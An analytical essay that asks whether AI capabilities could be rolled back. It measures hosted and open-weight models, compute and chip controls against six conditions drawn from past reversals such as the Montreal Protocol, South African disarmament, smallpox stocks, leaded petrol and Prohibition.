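# Could AI capabilities be rolled back? AI measured against the conditions of past technology reversals

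## What it would mean to roll back an AI capability

To roll back a technology is to take away a capability that people already use. Governments and companies have done this before. They removed ozone-depleting chemicals from most products and leaded petrol from filling stations, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons. Whether anyone could do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on what would be withdrawn, since the term covers files on hard disks, paid online services, work habits and data centres.

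The question became practical in the second half of 2026. In September the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, in its introduction to Connor Martin's analysis *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that incidents and warnings had pushed the risk of self-improving AI into the centre of public debate. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but still asked for a slowdown. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic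 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees tentative signs of large cross-party majorities for AI "kill switches" in the newly elected US Congress.

Nearly all of this concerns models that do not exist yet. Amodei calls stopping development "infeasible," but that does not settle what anyone could do about a capability that is already out in the world and turns out to have been a mistake.

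### Rollback, pause, ban and phaseout

Scholars of nuclear weapons use the word rollback in much the same sense. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* examines states that turned back from nuclear weapons, and its abstract places "nuclear hedging" between pursuit of the weapon and rollback. A hedging state has no bomb but keeps the ability to build one. A company can take the same middle position with AI by switching a model off and keeping everything it needs to switch it on again.

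A pause stops the development of more capable systems while existing ones stay in use. Most proposals for restraint are pauses, including some that sound far more drastic. The campaigners at If Anyone Builds It believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone and want governments to ban advanced AI research, but their *Can a technology really be stopped?* says that "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away". Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose researchers have drawn up plans for a global halt, makes the same allowance in *The Closing Window* (2026). The regime he describes prohibits large training runs but lets people keep using existing models, as long as those models are not themselves catastrophically dangerous.

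A ban before first use keeps a capability from reaching anyone. Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, but it was never built, so nobody had to give one up. Anthropic is trying a small version of such a ban. Lotz reported that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. A ban before first use is in one respect much easier than a rollback, because nobody has yet built a business or a routine on the capability.

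A phaseout with exemptions takes a capability away from most users but leaves it with some. Leaded fuel, for example, stayed legal for small piston-engined aircraft long after road vehicles stopped using it. Whether this counts as a rollback depends on who keeps the exemption and what they can do with it. A few small aircraft matter little for lead in city air, but if an AI model could help design a weapon, one exempt laboratory with poor security might matter as much as a thousand ordinary users.

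Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines "withdrawal" as a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" as a measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have received it. Recall is closer to rollback. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so the legal idea of taking back an AI model already exists. But the Act defines a recall by its aim, so a failed attempt to disable a model still counts as a recall in law, though it is not a rollback.

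### How a model is made, run and copied

The models discussed here are general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. How a model behaves depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the model predicts the data well. The first stage, pretraining, is the longest and most expensive, and it gives the model its basic abilities. Shorter stages afterwards, known as post-training, add skills and shape how the model responds to users. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

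Training and inference both need AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). People in the field call the computing capacity of these chips "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, or in H100-equivalents, where one is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip.

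According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers at once takes far more than that, but anyone who wants the capability for themselves needs only the weights and a small set of suitable chips. The weights are a file of about one terabyte for the leading published models, roughly what an ordinary external hard drive holds.

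Who can take the capability back depends on who holds that file. The weights of a hosted model stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet without ever holding the model itself. The weights of an open-weight model are published by its developer for anybody to download. Anthony Aguirre states the underlying contrast in *Keep the Future Human*: software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders, while hardware does neither, and auditors can count it.

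Some recent models, though, give better answers when they run for longer on a problem, so part of what they can do depends on the chips the user can afford. A person with a copy of the model and four GPUs may get less out of it than a large company can.

### Five things that "rolling back AI" could mean

Rolling back AI could mean switching off one hosted model, deleting every copy of a published model, ending a particular use, removing the capacity to train stronger models, or dismantling installed chips. Different people would have to act in each case, and success in one can leave the others unaffected.

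The simplest rollback is to switch off a hosted model, because its provider can act alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists measures of increasing severity: slow a customer's access, suspend that customer, retire a version of the model on a published timetable, and shut down the whole service in a catastrophe. Four vendors have some of these measures in place. Anthropic's usage policy escalates from throttling to suspension to termination, and Google's cloud platform has procedures for revoking access to designated models. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was an action of this kind.

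In such a case people lose access to the model, but the developer still has the weights, much as the United States kept a reserve of warheads after the Cold War that it had taken out of service but not dismantled. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* defends that reserve as insurance and as something that made the cuts easier to accept. A government that wanted more than a switched-off model would want the weights deleted. The developer may well delete them, but Barnett sees no way to prove this to a rival state. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved intermediate versions, and the developer, who is best placed to keep a copy, is the party under inspection.

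Rolling back an AI capability does not bring back the staff and routines it replaced, so an organisation that has reorganised its work around an AI system can end up less capable than it was before adopting the system. *AI Debris* (2026) treats this condition as a separate stage of risk after shutdown.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer can take down the download page, and the Commission can request that it do so, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He was writing about models more dangerous than those now in circulation, but his reasoning is based on how files spread, so it applies equally to harmless models. He says that if a developer has shared the weights with only a limited group, authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but would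 struggle to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

Ending one kind of use, such as designing pathogens or automating AI research, leaves the model itself in place. The provider of a hosted model can refuse the request or close the account. For models that run elsewhere, somebody has to monitor the chips, either to detect forbidden work or to confirm that they run only approved models. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult, since even small clusters would need monitoring. One alternative is to build the limit into the model before publication, so that nobody can retrain it for the forbidden purpose. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives such models its lowest grade of technical readiness, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

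Removing the capacity to train stronger models would restrict developers but leave the public with the AI it already has. *The Closing Window* describes a regime in which states cap the compute that any training run may use, gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory to those data centres, and restrict research that would help developers get round the cap. The regime restricts research because algorithmic progress each year reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a training run of the same length two years from now would need about 11,000 at the low rate and fewer than 30 at the high rate. A cap on large clusters would stay effective for some years at the low rate, but at the high rate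 it would stop working soon after states had negotiated it.

Dismantling the installed chips is the least selective of the five targets. Nobody can train or run a large model, hosted or published, without suitable chips, so removing them would affect the other four targets too, and would end nearly everything useful the chips were doing. Barnett mentions a milder form as a last resort, in which states disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. Any version has to deal with chips that companies have already sold and scattered, which he considers much harder to track than new ones leaving the factory. A moratorium on chip production, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also describe, avoids that problem by leaving the installed chips alone, which makes it a pause rather than a rollback.

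### Hard cases

Suppose that Anthropic retired its best model tomorrow and OpenAI offered the same abilities a month later. This is best described as a rollback of one model and a month's interruption of the capability, because Anthropic's customers could open accounts with OpenAI and regain what they had lost. South Africa's nuclear disarmament was different. It counts as a rollback although other states kept their bombs, since South Africa could not get the use of those bombs as a customer can get the use of a competitor's model.

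Such interruptions would probably be short. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. If those gaps are right, one company acting alone would delay a capability by a few months at most, and all the American companies acting together would delay it by perhaps a year, unless Chinese developers joined them. Amodei has an interest in describing the race as close, because that makes a six-week delay look generous, but the order of magnitude matters more here than the exact figure.

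Anthropic's delay raises a different problem, because pausing training did not roll back any capability. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News, every existing Claude model stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued, so customers lost no abilities and Anthropic kept its chips, staff and methods.

A twenty-year halt might erode a capability in ways a shorter one would not. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing warheads depends on skills that pass from person to person and that no document fully captures. If design stopped and no new generation learned these skills, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a state that wanted them back would have to partly reinvent them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear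 Disarmament*, builds on this idea, arguing that lasting disarmament means unravelling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions that sustains the weapons.

A long enough halt could erode the skill of training frontier models in the same way. It could not make existing models unusable, because running a finished model doesn't require its makers' skill. Saved models also pose a problem unique to AI, because once models can do AI research themselves, their files hold some of the know-how that the halt was supposed to let lapse.

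### The six conditions

Explanations of why past reversals succeeded commonly credit six conditions:

- **Few holders:** only a small number of people, firms or states have the capability and would have to give it up.
- **Available substitutes:** something else does the same job at a bearable cost and without the same harm.
- **Concentrated producers:** a handful of suppliers make something that every user needs, so that whoever controls the suppliers can cut off everyone else.
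- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check that the holders have really given the capability up.
- **Low economic dependence:** withdrawal causes little loss once people have adjusted, however widely they used the technology before.
- **Shared perception of harm:** the parties who would have to agree believe that the technology does serious damage, and have roughly the same damage in mind.

AI may well meet these conditions for some rollback targets and not for others. A hosted model has one holder, while a published one may have thousands, and nobody has a list of them. Because chip-making is concentrated, governments have leverage over the next generation of training clusters, but almost none over a model file that someone downloaded last year. Economic dependence would make it hard to dismantle the installed chips, but would barely affect the retirement of a single model whose customers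 have alternatives.

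## Past reversals and the six conditions drawn from them

People usually cite the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as proof that the world can withdraw a technology it relies on. It is a good case, but it fits some of the six conditions poorly, as do the other well-known reversals.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and very stable. By the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was a problem, because it lets CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

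Anyone with a fridge held CFCs, but only a few companies produced them, though counts differ. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers, while Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a figure of 15 manufacturers. A reader's comment under Roger Pielke Jr.'s *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* quotes a former Dutch environment minister, who said of 38 companies in 1988, "You can put them all in one room". The largest producer, DuPont, had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

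DuPont at first fought regulation. In 1975 it claimed that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. By the mid-1980s the CFC business was less attractive. The US had ended most aerosol uses in the 1970s, which left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes looked like a better business because they would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies had the skill to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were on sale. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986 because only governments could create a market for substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the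 shortages that followed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to a Clinton White House account, they agreed to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, with ten extra years for developing countries with low consumption. Six months later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont called for a total phaseout, which the Los Angeles Times described as a "dramatic reversal" in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end production by 2000.

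Parties to the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a government that refused to sign risked losing its suppliers and export customers. A fund that had collected $5 billion by late 2023 helped poorer parties pay for switching, and this drew in China, among others.

Compliance checks rely mostly on self-reporting. Each government reports its annual production, consumption and trade, and a committee of ten parties reviews the figures and names the countries in breach. UN agencies and the World Bank, which run the funded projects, confirm some of the data. A government that did not know about an illegal factory, or did not want to know, could easily pass these checks.

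That happened with CFC-11, a gas used mostly in foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and as the gas in old foam leaked away, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or about 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a northern source. After 2012, air rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also became rich in other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Changes in stratospheric circulation might explain up to half of the apparent rise, but could not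 explain all of it in their models. Leaks from demolished buildings were too small to account for the rise, which left unreported new production as the explanation.

A 2019 study used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The Chinese government cracked down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that the region's emissions had fallen to 5.0 thousand tonnes a year by 2019, below the 7.2 thousand a year before the rise.

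The extra emissions were less than 4% of the late-1980s peak of about 350 thousand tonnes, so air sampling caught fairly modest cheating without anyone entering a factory. But the sampling took more than five years and never located the whole source. The method works only because the banned product escapes into shared air, and it needs monitoring stations. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

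Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the treaty has removed nearly 99% of the substances it bans. Its weak spot is an exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The negotiators expected this use to shrink and thought only 0.5% of the material would escape, but use has grown by 163% since 2000 and the escape rate is about 3.6%. A study from April 2026 estimates that the exemption could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade, mostly because of weather. Scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) still expect recovery by the 2070s.

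### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa's government built its nuclear bombs in secret and was their only holder. It had finished six and started on a seventh when F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to get rid of them. Technicians had taken them apart by the middle of 1991, when the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

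So the dismantling came before any outside check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used old operating records to work out how much uranium the enrichment plant had produced, then compared that with the uranium in store. The figures agreed within the margin of error, which is about as much as old records can show. Officials had also destroyed most of the design documents, which made it harder to rebuild the bombs or check the history. The government kept the highly enriched uranium, under international safeguards.

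Very few people depended on South Africa's nuclear weapons programme for a living. It employed a few hundred people at a time and, by de Klerk's account, had cost less than a billion rand in total. Nothing replaced the bomb, but South Africa had less need of it because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bomb also hindered the country's return to normal diplomatic and trading relations. Some critics add that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. Under any of these explanations, the government no longer wanted the bomb, and that is not one of the six conditions.

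### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. After that the virus survived only in laboratories, about 75 of which had held samples in the mid-1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to seize the samples, so it asked each laboratory to destroy its stock or send it to an approved centre. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had almost certainly escaped from a research laboratory in her building, which made keeping the virus look reckless. By the end of 1983 only two official collections were left, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow that was later moved to Siberia.

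Laboratories lost very little by giving up the smallpox virus. The vaccine contains a different, milder virus, so countries could keep making it without the smallpox virus, which no commercial product needed. Everyone agreed about the harm, since smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone.

Checking was the weak part, because WHO inspects the two official collections but took each government's word about everything else. In 2014, staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, two of which still held live virus. The two remaining holders have repeatedly postponed destroying their stocks. Destroying them may matter less each year, because in 2017 Canadian scientists disclosed that they had assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for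 about $100,000.

### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and by the 1970s nearly all petrol contained it. The holders were the world's motorists, but only a handful of firms ever made the additive. By the end, only Innospec still supplied it for cars, from a plant in north-west England.

Refiners could replace lead with other additives and extra processing for roughly a cent or two a litre. In the United States, the first big shift to unleaded fuel came more from smog rules than from fear of lead. To meet those rules, carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975, and lead ruins the converters. The clearest evidence of harm came after the shift had begun. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Compliance was easy to check because any laboratory could test a sample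 from a pump.

Even so, the phase-out was slow. When the UN's environment programme began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries still sold leaded petrol, and the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. Having a single producer sped things up less than one might expect, because it helps only if the host government wants to shut that producer down. Britain banned leaded petrol for its own motorists in 2000 but went on letting the plant export the additive. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in an English court to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it.

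### The failure: alcohol Prohibition

Forty-six of the 48 US states ratified the constitutional amendment that banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drink from January 1920. Production looked fairly easy to control at that point. There were over a thousand breweries and several hundred distilleries, all known to the tax authorities, and the government closed them or moved them to other products.

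Anyone with sugar, yeast and a few weeks can make alcohol. During Prohibition, supply moved to home stills, smugglers and stolen industrial alcohol, and doctors could still prescribe whisky. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents to police the whole country. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists estimate drinking from evidence such as arrests and deaths from liver disease. Their estimates suggest that consumption dropped to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then climbed back to 60 or 70% within several years. The rollback was partial, and it cost the government tax revenue. Alcohol taxes had brought in about a third of federal revenue before the income tax arrived in 1913, and in the Depression the lost money became a strong argument for repeal, which came in December 1933. Temperance campaigners blamed drink for ruined families, but millions of drinkers did not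 think their own drinking did such harm.

| | CFCs | South Africa's bombs | Smallpox stocks | Leaded petrol | Alcohol in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | No | Yes, one state | Yes, about 75 laboratories | No | No |
| Available substitutes | Partly: candidates, not products | No, but the need had shrunk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concentrated producers | Yes, 38 firms at most | No outside supplier involved | No outside supplier involved | Yes, finally one | Only on paper |
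| Verifiability | Partly: self-reporting and air sampling | Partly, after the fact | Weak | Good | Poor |
| Low economic dependence | Yes, in hindsight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared perception of harm | Among the negotiating governments | Inside the government | Nearly universal | Late and gradual | No |
| Result | Nearly 99% gone | Complete | Two official holders left | Gone from road fuel | Repealed after 13 years |

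### Were the CFC substitutes ready?

The table's most disputed entry is the one on CFC substitutes. Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist that the idea of ready-made alternatives is "simply erroneous". Any competent chemist could name a couple of dozen plausible replacements as soon as CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, but DuPont reported in 1979 that all of them had serious problems and would cost at least twice as much, and that developing one would take ten years. Then the threat of broad regulation faded, and within a year DuPont and the other producers had stopped their research. When the threat returned in 1986, DuPont gave the government the same assessment, having done no work in between. According to Parson, the breakthroughs began in early 1988, after governments had already agreed to cut production by half.

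Reporting from the time supports him. In March 1988 CNN Money (1988) described chemical companies on three continents testing candidates ranging from modified CFCs to compounds made from crushed orange peel, which suggests they did not yet have a finished product.

Parson blames the opposite story on a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, who said DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. His description fits an article that James Maxwell published that year with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell's 1997 paper with Briscoe is more careful. It says only that European producers suspected a breakthrough, and it describes DuPont's own progress as limited. Parson and the 1997 paper roughly agree on the chemistry but differ about motive. Parson thinks DuPont reacted "in panic" to the scientific findings of March 1988, while Maxwell and Briscoe think it had effectively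 made the decision two years earlier, for profit.

Pielke, a political scientist, takes a middle view. DuPont had identified the leading alternative by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, which gave politicians some reason to believe a ban was practical. The threat of a ban then gave companies a reason to finish the work. Pielke quotes Karen Litfin, who compared the relationship between alternatives and regulation to that of a chicken and an egg.

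The on-and-off research is the best evidence here, since DuPont had the same list of chemicals throughout but stopped work when the threat of regulation went away and resumed when it came back. But the threat only brought known candidates through development, and it's much less clear that it could have produced a substitute where chemists had no idea what to try. Some replacements came from electronics firms instead of chemical companies. These firms didn't wait for DuPont and switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) adds that time-limited exemptions for essential uses meant the treaty never required the impossible.

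### How much alarm did the treaty need?

Pielke also questions the last condition. In a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents called it a serious concern. The United States had signed the treaty a few months before the poll and ratified it a few months after. The science wasn't settled either. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the danger in 1982, and the measurements that firmly tied chlorine to the ozone hole came out just after the signing.

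The poll probably understates what the public did. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Johnson Wax and other consumer goods companies dropped CFCs from their sprays in 1975, after the first warnings, under pressure from shoppers. This put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. They also think the frightening image of a "hole" in 1985 broke a political stalemate that had persisted through years of reports about gradual thinning. Public alarm therefore mattered, but mostly a decade before the treaty and largely through shopping. By 1987 those who had to agree were a few dozen governments and a handful of companies. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) credits much of the treaty's success to the chemical industry's change of side.

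### Evidence from arms control and abandoned projects

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, reviews attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It attributes success to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing or the danger of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check that others do too, and on whether the number of countries needed is small enough.

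Military value comes first on the list. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most states have given up using gas while the nuclear powers keep their bombs, because the bombs are decisive in a way that gas is not. Two of the six conditions, few holders and verifiability, are on the list almost unchanged. Concentrated producers and economic dependence are missing, presumably because armies do not buy on an open market. Military value replaces both substitutes and dependence.

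Scharre and Lamberth also find that inspections are not always needed. The 1925 ban on using poison gas and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets had no formal checks. In wartime, armies kept to such rules because they expected the enemy to respond in kind. This finding is less useful for rollback because many of their successes are limits on use. A country can refrain from using gas for an entire war while keeping full stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth would rightly count that as restraint, but the country still has the capability.

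Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, dropped or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. His longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says still need proper study. He argues that such cases are easy to miss because a weapon nobody built leaves few traces, and because people tend to dismiss them afterwards by deciding the technology would never have worked.

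Maas is probably right that restraint is more common than it looks, but most of his cases are projects that stopped before anyone depended on them. The end of US weather modification after the Vietnam War is one of the few withdrawals of a technology already in use. The causes are also hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the limited range of early batteries seems at least as good an explanation. He thinks past restraint was easier when a technology had a long development path with no profitable product along the way, when one institution was in charge, and when the public disliked it. None of these exactly matches any of the six conditions.

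### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

The five cases here cannot show that any of the six conditions causes success. The conditions can be met or unmet in 64 combinations, and four of the cases are famous because they succeeded. A single reversal that lacked a condition can still show that the condition isn't necessary.

Four of the six fail that test. CFCs and leaded petrol had holders around the world. CFC substitutes were not ready when governments agreed to the cuts. South Africa and the smallpox laboratories needed no concentrated supplier, because the holders themselves gave up what they had. Neither of those two cases was well verified at the time, because South Africa took its bombs apart unobserved and WHO relied on what governments told it.

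Low economic dependence and a shared perception of harm hold up as conditions, but only because of how people measure them. CFCs score low on dependence because we score them in hindsight, after industry adjusted. Anyone who had asked DuPont in 1975 would have rated them as essential to the economy. Governments hardly ever withdraw something without believing it does damage, so the harm condition is close to true by definition. The cases differ in who had to believe it. For CFCs it was a few dozen governments and in South Africa it was one cabinet, while Prohibition also depended on drinkers believing that alcohol was harmful.

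Whether the six conditions are sufficient is harder to test, because that would require a case that met all six and still was not reversed, and none of the five is such a case. Nuclear weapons come fairly close. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* counts nine states with nuclear weapons in 2023, and four that gave all of theirs up: South Africa and three that had inherited Soviet warheads. Only a few states have the weapons, their economies do not depend on them, and hardly anyone disputes that the weapons are terrible, but these states keep them because they have no substitute.

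Some conditions seem able to make up for others. CFCs and leaded petrol had millions of users, but the small number of producers made up for that. Scharre and Lamberth report something similar for the Cold War. US–Soviet treaties had complicated rules, which usually weaken an agreement, but only two parties had to accept them. A holder's wish to give up a technology can make up for weak verification, as with South Africa's nuclear weapons. A credible deadline made up for unfinished substitutes, at least where chemists already had candidates.

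All four successes had either few holders or few producers, and Prohibition had neither once production moved into people's kitchens. This is the firmest pattern in the table, though it rests on only five cases. The number of producers also stays small only while production is difficult or unattractive. Large multinationals dominated CFC production in 1987, but by the 2010s someone in eastern China could make CFC-11 in large quantities without the treaty's own reporting system detecting it.

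## Few holders: who has AI capabilities and how fast they spread

All four successful reversals described above involved technologies with few holders or few producers. Only a handful of holders have the most advanced AI capabilities, but a much larger group, which nobody has counted, is some months behind them. The time available to roll back a new capability is roughly the time it takes to spread from the first group to the second.

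### Who counts as a holder

A holder is anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and can run them without the developer's help. OpenAI holds GPT-6 Astra, its leading hosted model. Astra's customers only have access, which ends when OpenAI closes their accounts. A cloud company that runs a hosted model for its developer also has the weights, so a recall must include that company. There are few such companies, and the developer knows who they are.

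Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model is a holder, even if they have never used it. Holders who own no AI chips can rent them. Other people pay firms such as Fireworks or Together to run open-weight models for them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested several Chinese models through these two firms. Customers of such firms only have access to a model, but they can become holders at any time by downloading it.

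A company that only has access to a hosted model can also acquire some of its abilities. It can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The new model then holds some of the original's abilities in its own weights, though it may copy some better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

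### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training is expensive because the chips readjust every weight for each batch of text, over trillions of words. One chip would need centuries, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so running it only requires the chips to process one user's text at a time.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the training run would have taken roughly 1,800 H100s for three months. The same calculation for Grok 4, a hosted model from Elon Musk's xAI, gives about 160,000 chips, although Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. These estimates leave out the experiments before a final run, which can use more compute than the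 run itself.

Running a model mostly requires memory, because the chips have to hold all its weights. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers sell servers with eight of them, which can just about hold a leading open-weight model of about a terabyte. A company can buy one of these servers, and anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour.

Smaller models need even less hardware. One with 30 billion weights, compressed to about half a byte per weight, fits on a single gaming graphics card.

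### Counting the holders

Very few organisations make the best models. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three places on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Google DeepMind and Meta also had models within five points of the best in Epoch AI's list from May, and xAI is a plausible fifth company. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, likewise writes of a "handful of actors" who can build the most capable systems, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026).

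At least four developers publish strong open-weight models: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all Chinese. In the May list, their best published models scored between 146 and 152, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI and Google also publish models, but these are weaker than the ones they sell. Epoch AI's list of models small enough to run on a gaming card adds over a dozen more organisations, including Mistral in France, LG in South Korea and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. The total is probably a few dozen developers, comparable to the number of companies that made CFCs.

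Cutting off the producers of CFCs eventually cut off the users, because fridges leak and spray cans run out. Published weights never run out, so the people who downloaded them are holders as well as the people who made them, and nobody knows how many there are. The Epoch AI review of its 2025 findings says that open models that run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. That overstates access, because the finding rests on a gaming card that costs up to $2,500, and most computers have nothing comparable. But even a tiny fraction of billions is far more holders than any authority could visit.

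Cost does not limit the number of holders much either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared what two models cost to run on hacking exercises that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

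### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually express the lag of open models behind closed ones in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high on the same index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher, so a short lag does not mean that open models have nearly caught up with the best.

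| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
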